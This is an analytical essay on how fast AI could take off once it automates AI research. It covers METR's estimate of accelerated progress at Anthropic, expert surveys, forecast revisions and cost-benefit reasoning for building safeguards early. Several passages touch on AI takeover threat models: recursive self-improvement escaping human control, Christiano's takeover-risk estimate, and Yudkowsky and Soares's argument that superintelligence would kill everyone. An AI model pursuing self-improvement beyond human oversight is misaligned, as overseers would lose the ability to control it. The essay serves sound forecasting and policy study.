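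People also give different answers depending on what they are asked. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but said that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. These answers are compatible, because someone who uses AI to build a chart in ten minutes instead of a day works much faster, but may never have thought the chart worth a day. Similarly, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

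METR's central estimate rests on benchmark scores and redacted evidence, so the doubts about self-reports don't undermine it. But they do make the agreement between Cotra's tenfold figure and the staff's twelvefold figure less convincing. By the reasoning behind the table, a twelvefold gain would speed up overall progress 2.2 to 2.6 times. If the staff exaggerated fourfold, the real gain would be threefold and would speed up overall progress only 1.4 to 1.5 times.

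### From a doubled pace to superintelligence within a year

Cotra argues that a simple extrapolation from METR's result implies superintelligence within a year, sooner than most outside researchers had projected, but calls the extrapolation naive. It depends on the acceleration compounding, with each improvement in AI continuing to speed up the next.

A made-up example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away at Anthropic's earlier pace, and the company is now moving twice as fast, as METR estimated. If the pace stays at that level, superintelligence will take five years. If the pace doubles again after every two years' worth of progress, measured at the earlier pace, it will take just under two years. If the pace doubles after every one year's worth, it will take just under one year.

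METR's figure of 1.9 compares average growth before and after October 2025, so it is evidence that the pace rose, but not that it is still rising. Faster progress in the second half of the past year than in the first would be better evidence of compounding, but scores from a few models are too noisy to show that clearly.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the assumption some support, reporting that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the extrapolation seriously and regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra's own point that ideas get harder to find also counts against the assumption. If sustaining a doubled pace takes a tenfold gain in labour, a quadrupled pace will take far more, and the growth models do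 not establish whether AI can supply that labour quickly enough.

### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI has also studied its own research. In September it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, and its agents were handling more complex tasks and succeeding more often. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), examines where the agents still perform unevenly.

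The goal is easier to reach because an intern has a supervisor. An agent that fails half of its shorter tasks can still finish a longer one if someone notices when it goes wrong.

Doubling an agent's success rate on single tasks much more than doubles its success rate on long projects. Suppose a project consists of five such tasks in a row, all five must succeed, and the chance of success on each is independent of the others. An unaided agent that succeeds at 25 percent of single tasks would finish about one project in 1,000. At 50 percent, it would finish one in 32, a 32-fold improvement, though still useless for most purposes.

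Uneven performance also holds agents back. If an agent does four of a project's five tasks perfectly but nearly always fails the fifth, it will nearly always fail the project. People will remain essential to a project as long as agents are unreliable at any necessary part of it.

Success rates also depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. A rising success rate understates agents' improvement if researchers give them harder work as they come to trust them, and overstates it if researchers have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail. OpenAI's researchers are using agents more and more, which shows that they find them useful but not how much faster the models improve. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with such measures, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks.

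### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR is best known for measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. This method works well until models can do nearly all the test tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress.

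The interval is so wide because METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had estimated how long a person would take instead of timing someone. Longer tasks are hard to add, since timing a person on a three-month task takes three months, and a model might master the task before the person finishes.

METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), introduced a new set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some are far longer than the old ones and others are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful.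 Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing evaluations is part of METR's own research, so that result is unusually direct evidence about whether AI can do AI research. But it is hard to track progress with this measure, because a model could improve a great deal from one year to the next and still score zero if its designs remained useless.

Even a precise time horizon is hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress across a series of models could be fast in the first range and then appear to slow down without any change in the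 pace of research.

### The sceptical reading

Some people had doubted the signs of acceleration before METR's assessment came out. In a sceptical account of recursive self-improvement from late September, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that an intelligence explosion is not imminent (Naam 2026, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, as summarised in Smith 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*). Naam had earlier questioned whether Claude Mythos Preview was as large an advance as Anthropic's index suggested, and tried to put its score on the same scale as public ones.

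*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that advance, gives two reasons for doubt. Mythos Preview seems to belong to a new class of larger models, so Anthropic may have made a single jump by using more computing power than usual, and progress would then slow again. Anthropic may also optimise its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores.

METR's assessment largely answers the first objection because it included scores for later, unreleased models, which had kept rising quickly. The public models alone could also fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in pace afterwards. Mowshowitz notes that the new data raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR was also confident that training compute wasn't growing faster, which counts against the idea that the improvement came simply from Anthropic spending more on compute,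 though outsiders can't check all of METR's evidence.

A weaker version of the objection could still be right. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace also fits the scores well. That would still be a lasting acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's central estimate.

METR has not ruled out that Anthropic's benchmarks overstate its models' abilities, though one of its explanations for the 1.4 figure is that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Outsiders can't tell which is right. The baseline is also uncertain. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, a return to its normal pace would look like acceleration.

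The largest open question is whether the acceleration extends beyond tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of the several AI capability measures it examined, and these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can grade the answers. METR's November 20 results, which showed strong coding and weak judgement, fit this pattern. Naam could therefore be right to doubt that an explosion is imminent, even if Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before.

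### Teams of people and AI

All of these figures describe people and AI working together. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to train a larger model. METR measured how quickly such a team at Anthropic produces models that do better on defined tasks. That rate doesn't measure how long any of those models would need for a problem like the battery, where nobody knows the answer or can correct the model's mistakes.

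An AI working beyond human ability could make progress faster or slower than a team of humans and AI. Suppose a model proposes 100 experiments a week, and an experienced researcher picks out the five worth running. If the researcher leaves and the model can't tell good experiments from bad ones, it has to run all 100 and needs 20 times as much computing power to make the same discoveries. If the model's judgement is better than the researcher's, it no longer has to wait for a person to read its proposals, and it may find good experiments that the researcher would have rejected. The team's benchmark scores could improve twice as fast in either case, because the model's own judgement is hardly tested while the researcher is choosing the experiments.

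## What experts forecast, and how their forecasts have held up

No company has yet run its AI research without people, so nobody can measure how fast such research would go. We have to rely on forecasts, which depend heavily on judgement. AI researchers have answered surveys about takeoff speed for more than a decade, and a few forecasters have published their views often enough for us to compare those views with events.

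### Surveys of researchers

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They asked people to suppose that machines could already do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to estimate how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every person in most professions within the next two years, and within thirty.

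| Group | Replies | Median, within 2 years | Median, within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

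The overall figure of 75 percent depends a lot on who replied. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that the largest group came from conferences on artificial general intelligence, a specialised field whose members typically expected human-level AI sooner than the other respondents did. The most-cited authors gave only 50 percent.

The same paper describes a poll in which Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. None chose the next ten years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never. These answers are weak evidence about takeoff speed, because someone who expected human-level AI in 2060 and superintelligence a week later would have chosen "more than 25 years", and so would someone who expected human-level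 AI in 2030 and a forty-year takeoff.

AI Impacts asked researchers about takeoff speed in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares the results. In 2023, the median researcher gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people within two years of reaching human level, and a 60 percent chance within thirty years. AI Impacts also asked about the argument that a feedback loop, in which AI does nearly all research, would make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The median researcher gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Nearly 300 researchers answered each of these questions in 2023.

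Researchers' answers about takeoff speed hardly changed in seven years, although their answers about dates changed a lot. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, to 2047. ChatGPT appeared between those two surveys and gave researchers new evidence about when AI might reach human level, but not about what would happen afterwards. The stable answers about speed therefore probably don't mean that researchers know how fast takeoff will be.

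Forecasts also depend on how the questions are worded. In the 2023 survey, respondents asked for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50 percent chance of existing gave a combined answer 17 years away. Respondents asked for the probability that it would exist in particular years gave answers that implied a 50 percent chance after 34 years. The questions about takeoff speed used fixed periods of two and thirty years, so they may have drawn slower forecasts than a question about how long takeoff would last.

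METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events. They asked respondents how likely a rapid acceleration would be if AI achieved various hypothetical results on tests. The answers can show which evidence would change people's minds, though eighteen people are too few to represent the field.

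Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They had invited 182, some found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, so those who agreed were probably more interested in the subject than most. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI gets better at coding and gradually becomes able to develop AI on its own. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers know more about unreleased systems but also have more to gain from rapid progress, so it isn't clear which group's forecasts deserve more trust.

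### What a 20 percent chance means

A forecast that superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027 is a statement of betting odds, since nobody can repeat the year to count how often it happens. Someone who believes the forecast should be equally willing to buy or sell, for 20 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if superintelligence arrives that year. Two honest people can give different odds after seeing the same evidence. Most takeoff forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so they don't apply if somebody does.

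A single outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 20 percent chance, about twenty should happen. But Sarma and colleagues warn that AI forecasting has too few settled forecasts for this check.

In the cases we have, people who expected fast progress have forecast better. Williams (2026) recalls in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025. Events given a 2.3 percent chance should still happen about one time in 43, so this doesn't prove that the superforecasters were careless, but the result was ten times as likely under a forecast of 23 percent. By contrast, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026 has held up surprisingly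 well.

Superforecasters sometimes expect faster progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a more recent survey in which superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2037. We also don't know whether people who predict the next few years well are any better at predicting what comes after human-level AI. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute says it hopes to learn more about long-range skill when the 2022 tournament's questions about 2030 have answers.

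### The record of the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts in enough detail that outsiders can track each revision. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario was faster than the team's best guesses. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion had moved later, to 2028, while they were working on it, and others on the team had later medians.

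In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model, and its median date for full coding automation moved later by three to five years. The date moved mainly because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before full coding automation than the old one had, not because of new evidence about AI.

The forecast timelines then shortened throughout 2026. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

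| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo) or superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | 2027 | 2027 |

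In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the change in April. The length of the coding tasks that AI could complete was growing faster than they had thought, and Kokotajlo now estimated that it was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he reduced what he thought an Automated Coder would need to do. He had thought it would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80 percent success, and now thought one-year tasks would be enough.

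In August the team added a simpler method in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*. It measures "uplift", which is how many times faster engineers code with AI, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's best guesses were a starting uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. With those values, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

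The date depends heavily on numbers nobody knows well. If the uplift in August was 1.2, the top of the range METR had measured (though METR thought its figures were too low), the date moves to May 2029. If the uplift was 2 but the doubling time was 3.5 months, it moves to November 2027. The team also extrapolated from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates, which made them somewhat more confident.

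Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic surprised them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from the report that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. The whole team now thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, whereas in August Kokotajlo had given only a 50 percent chance of one before 2029. The team also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of a TED-AI before 2028.

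The team's explanation of the error is preliminary. The first likely cause it lists is the effect of AI coding that is close to full automation. In December, the team had lengthened its forecast mainly by assuming smaller speed-ups before full automation, but it seems it should have assumed larger ones.

How well the original scenario has held up also depends on what one measures. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, and that by the team's own estimate the uplift from AI was only 17 percent of what the team had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that the leading companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. By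 November, the team thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

### How much to trust the November forecast

Lifland and colleagues reached their new forecast in several ways. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line put an SAR in the second half of 2027, and extending the uplift that employees reported put it in mid-2028. They also ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs in which AI's speed-up matched METR's estimate. The median SAR date in those runs was February 2027, but it was later when they also required the speed-up in May to be only 1.2.

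Filtering the runs has a serious weakness if fewer than 4 percent of them match what happened, because the forecast then depends on the model's most extreme settings, which are usually the ones its authors thought about least. The mismatch may also mean that the model is wrong. Suppose someone in August was 90 percent sure that the model was sound, and thought a speed-up this large had a 40 percent chance if it wasn't. The probability that the model was sound and the speed-up happened is 0.9 × 0.04 = 3.6 percent, and the probability that it was unsound and the speed-up happened is 0.1 × 0.4 = 4 percent. In November, that person should therefore think the model slightly more likely to be unsound than sound.

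The estimate of 1.7 could also be too high, since it depends on METR's judgement about how much of the acceleration came from AI. The straight-line forecast is more robust because it depends only on the recent pace of progress, not on what caused it. But several of the methods use data from a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, as it was in August.

### The disagreement in November 2026

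*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Both thought the difference was not huge and that people should prepare seriously in either case.

Erdil mainly doubts the software-only scenario, seeing too little evidence that AI could get many tenfold improvements out of a fixed pool of computing and real-world data before the gains ran out. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

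Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects that acceleration to eliminate weaknesses such as inefficient learning from data fairly quickly. This part of his argument matters most for a system facing problems nobody has solved, and it assumes that AI can do the research needed to fix its inefficient learning while it still has that weakness.

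Paul Christiano, who in 2018 proposed measuring takeoff by economic growth, now thinks takeoff could begin very soon. He told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if AI companies don't slow down. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. His main reason is that AI is doing more and more of AI development, so the quality and quantity of research labour could both rise quickly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he also cited METR's findings and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month.

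Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, but with different dates. Patel asked Christiano why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. One possible explanation is that companies take time to sell a new capability. Another is that recent gains are largest on tasks that are easy to check, which would be a reason to forecast longer timelines.

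Patel also changed position after AI's run of mathematical results. Earlier in 2026 Patel had expected superintelligence to be at least most of a decade away, but after those results Patel expected it by 2030. Some readers objected that today's AI is still too narrow. Patel agrees that GPT-6 is narrow, but says it does nearly everything much better than GPT-3, which came out about six years earlier. If AI that was unusually good at AI research made that much progress again in one year, the result could be far more general than the AI that produced it.

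Another objection is that people would still have to supply the data for each new skill. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, a model's initial training on large amounts of text, than better network designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more useful synthetic text, and neither requires expertise outside AI. This is a good answer for skills that people have written about at length, but it is less convincing for a new kind of laboratory work, because filtering can't recover knowledge that nobody has recorded.

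Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50 percent, though not far below. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a realistic possibility.

Williams, a philosopher, sympathises with the sceptics because people who expect superintelligence soon are predicting the largest and fastest transformation in history, which requires unusually strong evidence. But Williams finds none of the sceptical arguments decisive, and thinks the best of them dispute only how fast and how far AI will go. Williams therefore argues that sceptics should accept that they may be wrong, and that their opponents are right about the direction AI is heading.

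Forecasters can agree on the direction of AI progress and still disagree greatly about takeoff speed. One may expect AI to transform AI research in a year, and another in thirty. A good record of predicting which abilities AI will gain next is only weak evidence that a forecaster can predict how fast AI will improve after it reaches human level, because none of those successful predictions tested that.

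### Dates, speed and models

Suppose two forecasters both see a 60 percent chance of an SAR by the end of 2027. If it arrives by then, one sees an 80 percent chance of superintelligence within a year of its arrival, and the other sees a 30 percent chance. Their overall chances of superintelligence by this route would be 48 percent and 18 percent, a gap much like the one between Kokotajlo and Erdil. We can't tell from dates for superintelligence alone whether people disagree about when an SAR will arrive or about how soon superintelligence will follow.

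Forecasters can use events to correct their predictions of when an SAR will arrive, but not yet their predictions of how fast AI will advance afterward. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. Nothing that happened during 2026 directly tested either figure. Kokotajlo had already said in December that he didn't trust the team's model very much on dates, and trusted it even less on takeoff speed.

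Forecasts therefore depend heavily on judgement even when there is a model. In December, Lifland's result from the model was a 43 percent chance that this takeoff would last less than three years. Lifland raised it to 60 percent because the model left out some things that could speed up progress, such as AI automating chip production and a shift to research that needs less computing.

Uncertainty about which model is right is harder to express as a range. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, and doubts that anyone else knows it. When AI researchers are far more plentiful than computing power, progress could stall or become extremely fast. Suppose one model predicts a six-month takeoff, another predicts twenty years, and both seem equally plausible. Their average is just over ten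 years, which is unlikely under either model. As Ord showed, even several years of perfect measurements might not be enough to determine which kind of growth we are in.

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions, but Sarma and colleagues point out that even people with similar training who work in the same organisation and study the same data disagree widely.

### How wide an honest range should be

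Forecasters in this field often make large revisions. According to Wiblin (2026), forecast timelines across the AI world shortened in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, and lengthened again later that year. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Davidson's takeoff model originally gave 2040, but with newer data on computing and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

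There is a mathematical link between revisions and uncertainty. If a forecaster uses evidence well, then on average

variance at the start = sum of the squared revisions + variance that remains

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the forecast is, and the revisions here are changes in the expected date. Lifland's medians for roughly comparable milestones moved by about 2, 2, ½ and 2½ years between April 2025 and November 2026. The squares of those changes add up to 14.5, so the original standard deviation should have been at least 3.8 years. On a bell curve, that means an 80 percent range about ten years wide. The calculation is rough, since it uses medians and one person's revisions, but it shows why a forecast of "2030, give or take a year" would have been overconfident.

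The forecasters can fairly reply that this is normal updating. Someone who never changed a forecast in such an eventful year would be ignoring the evidence, and Lifland's published range was wide enough, running in December 2025 from mid-2027 at the 10th percentile to 2085 at the 90th. The team's forecasts also moved in both directions. The three moves toward earlier dates in 2026 don't prove a bias, because three independent moves would all go the same way by chance a quarter of the time. Mowshowitz is less forgiving. He thinks many people should have shortened their forecasts months before METR's report, because the companies had already described how fast they were moving.

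The reply fits some revisions better than others. The April revision followed new measurements, as forecast revisions should. The December revision mostly corrected the model, so the earlier model's range can't have included all the relevant uncertainty. In November the team inferred a speed-up that even its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance. A forecaster can allow for such errors by giving some probability to dates and speeds that the model almost rules out. This matters even more for takeoff speed than for dates, because no evidence has yet corrected forecasts of takeoff speed. Someone whose median is one year should still take both two months and ten years seriously.

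## How to plan when the speed is unknown

A government has to decide how to prepare for takeoff before it knows whether takeoff will last two months or ten years, and the two call for very different preparations. With ten years, it could train inspectors, try out rules on weaker systems and rewrite the ones that failed, but with only two months it would have to rely on the laws, staff and security it already had.

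### The argument for starting early

The usual argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Fast and slow takeoffs both have a real probability.
2. Some safeguards take longer to build than a fast takeoff would last.
3. Signs of a fast takeoff may come too late to start building then.
4. So people must begin some preparations before they know the speed.

Sceptics mostly deny that there is a real chance of a fast takeoff. Narayanan points to software, where many people expected a year earlier that output would explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached that point, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over whatever can be specified as a task, while people do the ill-defined work in between, which will continue to limit the pace. Smith summarises an economic argument by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas,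 who find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more than the last.

These are good reasons to think a fast takeoff is less likely, but the chance of one isn't negligible. As Ord showed, a few years of data can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. Narayanan also makes an exception for "full" recursive self-improvement, where AI builds its successors without people. He thinks the human bottleneck is essential for staying in control, and that full self-improvement is arguably a better target for regulation than thresholds of computing power or harm. His forecast of gradual progress therefore depends partly on nobody removing people from the process.

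It is easier to show that some safeguards take a long time. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this may have been because the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. They also imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis at ten times the speed. It would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a very different and much riskier course.

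AI would probably speed up software safeguards too, and it may speed up much technical safety research. A company in the middle of a fast takeoff would have an enormous number of AI workers, and it could assign half of them to find holes in its security. AI seems less likely to speed up a treaty. It could draft one in a minute, but governments would still have to decide whether to trust each other and the AI.

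In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare late warning signs to bacteria in a dish. If the bacteria double every hour and fill the dish at midnight, they cover less than 1 percent of it at five in the afternoon. Someone who waits until the growth is obvious has already lost most of the time they had to act.

The best objection is that we have had an early sign, because METR found an acceleration at Anthropic when it was only about twofold. But people can disagree for a long time about what such a sign means. Under the safety policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic's progress counts as "dramatically accelerated" if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, the company said in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.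 Cotra, who has read METR's public report and the policy, thinks the company had already crossed it.

A weakness of this conclusion is that early work may address the wrong problem. A law written for today's models might require tests that are useless for the systems of 2028, and officials may be slow to drop it. Whether this is a good reason to wait depends on how much would be wasted and how likely a fast takeoff is.

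### A worked decision

Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build. Building it now costs 1 unit more than waiting for a clear signal that takeoff has begun, and going through a takeoff without it costs 20. If takeoff lasts more than a year, there is time to build the safeguard after the signal. If it lasts less, there isn't. Writing p for the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, waiting has an expected cost of 20p. Building early is cheaper when

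20p > 1, or p > 5 percent

Now suppose early work is so often misdirected that getting a working safeguard in advance takes 10 units more than waiting. Building early is then worthwhile only if 20p exceeds 10, so p must be above 50 percent.

Kokotajlo's median takeoff is about a year, so he gives roughly a 50 percent chance to a takeoff of a year or less. He should clearly build the cheap safeguard and be roughly indifferent about the expensive one. The median researcher in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a 10 percent chance to a takeoff of two years or less, which might mean about 5 percent for one year or less. That researcher should be indifferent about the cheap safeguard and reject the expensive one. People with very different forecasts can therefore agree to build cheap safeguards early, and they mainly disagree about expensive ones.

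The thresholds also depend on how well the safeguard works. If it has a 50 percent chance of preventing the loss, the threshold for the cheap version rises to 10 percent, and the expensive version is never worth it. A warning before takeoff begins makes waiting safer. With three months' notice, only takeoffs shorter than nine months are too fast for waiting to work.

Planners can also choose something between building everything and building nothing. They could design the safeguard now, train a few people to build it and decide who will be in charge, so that construction takes four months instead of twelve. Suppose this preparation costs 0.3 units, or 1 unit if early work is often misdirected. Suppose also that a takeoff has a 20 percent chance of being shorter than a year and an 8 percent chance of being shorter than four months.

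| Choice | Expected cost if early work is well aimed | Expected cost if it is often misdirected |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a signal | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Build the whole safeguard now | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Design now, build after the signal | 1.9 | 2.6 |

Designing first is always close to the best choice here, and it is the best choice when nobody is sure what to build. But it is useless if takeoff lasts only two months, so someone who thought such a takeoff likely would still want to build at least part of the safeguard in advance.

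The figure of 20 for the harm of lacking a safeguard is invented, and people disagree about that harm as much as they do about speed. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little. Badly aimed regulation will often just slow AI down, which KatjaGrace counts as the same kind of mistake as too much regulation. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 20, even the expensive version of the safeguard would be worth building at a 1 percent chance of a fast takeoff.

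Someone who expects great benefits from AI will see much more harm in slowing it. People with fatal diseases would die waiting for drugs that AI might have helped design a few years earlier. KatjaGrace's point is more persuasive for a delay of months than for one of decades, although KatjaGrace also thinks a halt in AI development would be unlikely to last an extremely long time.

### Plans that work at only one speed

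In November 2026, Mowshowitz described two kinds of bad plan. One assumes we have more time than we would if superintelligence arrived in 2027. The other assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't.

A five-year research programme that will produce its first usable safety method in 2031 is a plan of the first kind. The researchers could improve it by aiming for a crude method within a year and then refining it, even if this made the final version later or slightly worse. Many ordinary institutions make the same mistake without noticing. For example, a ministry that commissions a report, consults on it and then drafts a law assumes the subject will be much the same in three years.

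If a campaign group spends its whole budget in 2027 and the year passes quietly, it will have no money left, and people who remember its warnings may be less inclined to listen to the next ones. Mowshowitz points out that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change when things happen, so a quiet 2027 would be weak evidence that 2029 will be quiet too.

A group can avoid both mistakes by dividing its money in proportion to the chance that each period will be the critical one. This is the best plan if the benefit of spending in the critical period grows with the logarithm of the amount, so that each doubling of the budget helps equally. A group with $10 million that gives 2027 a 30 percent chance, 2028 a 20 percent chance and later years a 50 percent chance would set aside $3 million, $2 million and $5 million. It should probably spend a little faster than this,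 since a good law passed or an expert trained in 2027 would still be useful in 2028.

A third mistake is to conclude that it is too early to do anything because nobody knows the speed. In the worked example, a person who waits is acting as though the chance of a fast takeoff were below 5 percent, and someone who doesn't know the speed can't be that confident. The same uncertainty also makes expensive emergency measures hard to defend.

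*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes "pacing" as choosing how fast AI development goes, faster when people are comfortable with security and resilience and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. Leicht says nobody knows what this means in practice, but expects governments to try it sooner or later, and thinks they will choose a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

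*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies made a similar request in an open letter in July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development. This is close to designing first and building later. A person could sign the letter without believing that it is time to use those tools.

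### Three views of what speed changes

Yudkowsky and Soares think takeoff speed doesn't change the outcome. Their argument that superintelligence would kill everyone requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses us. They think an AI is fairly likely to improve itself with unprecedented speed, but their argument doesn't depend on this. Speed matters to them because it affects how long people can wait before acting. Our ancestors took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to travel the rest, so an observer who planned to step in at the halfway point would have had almost no time left.

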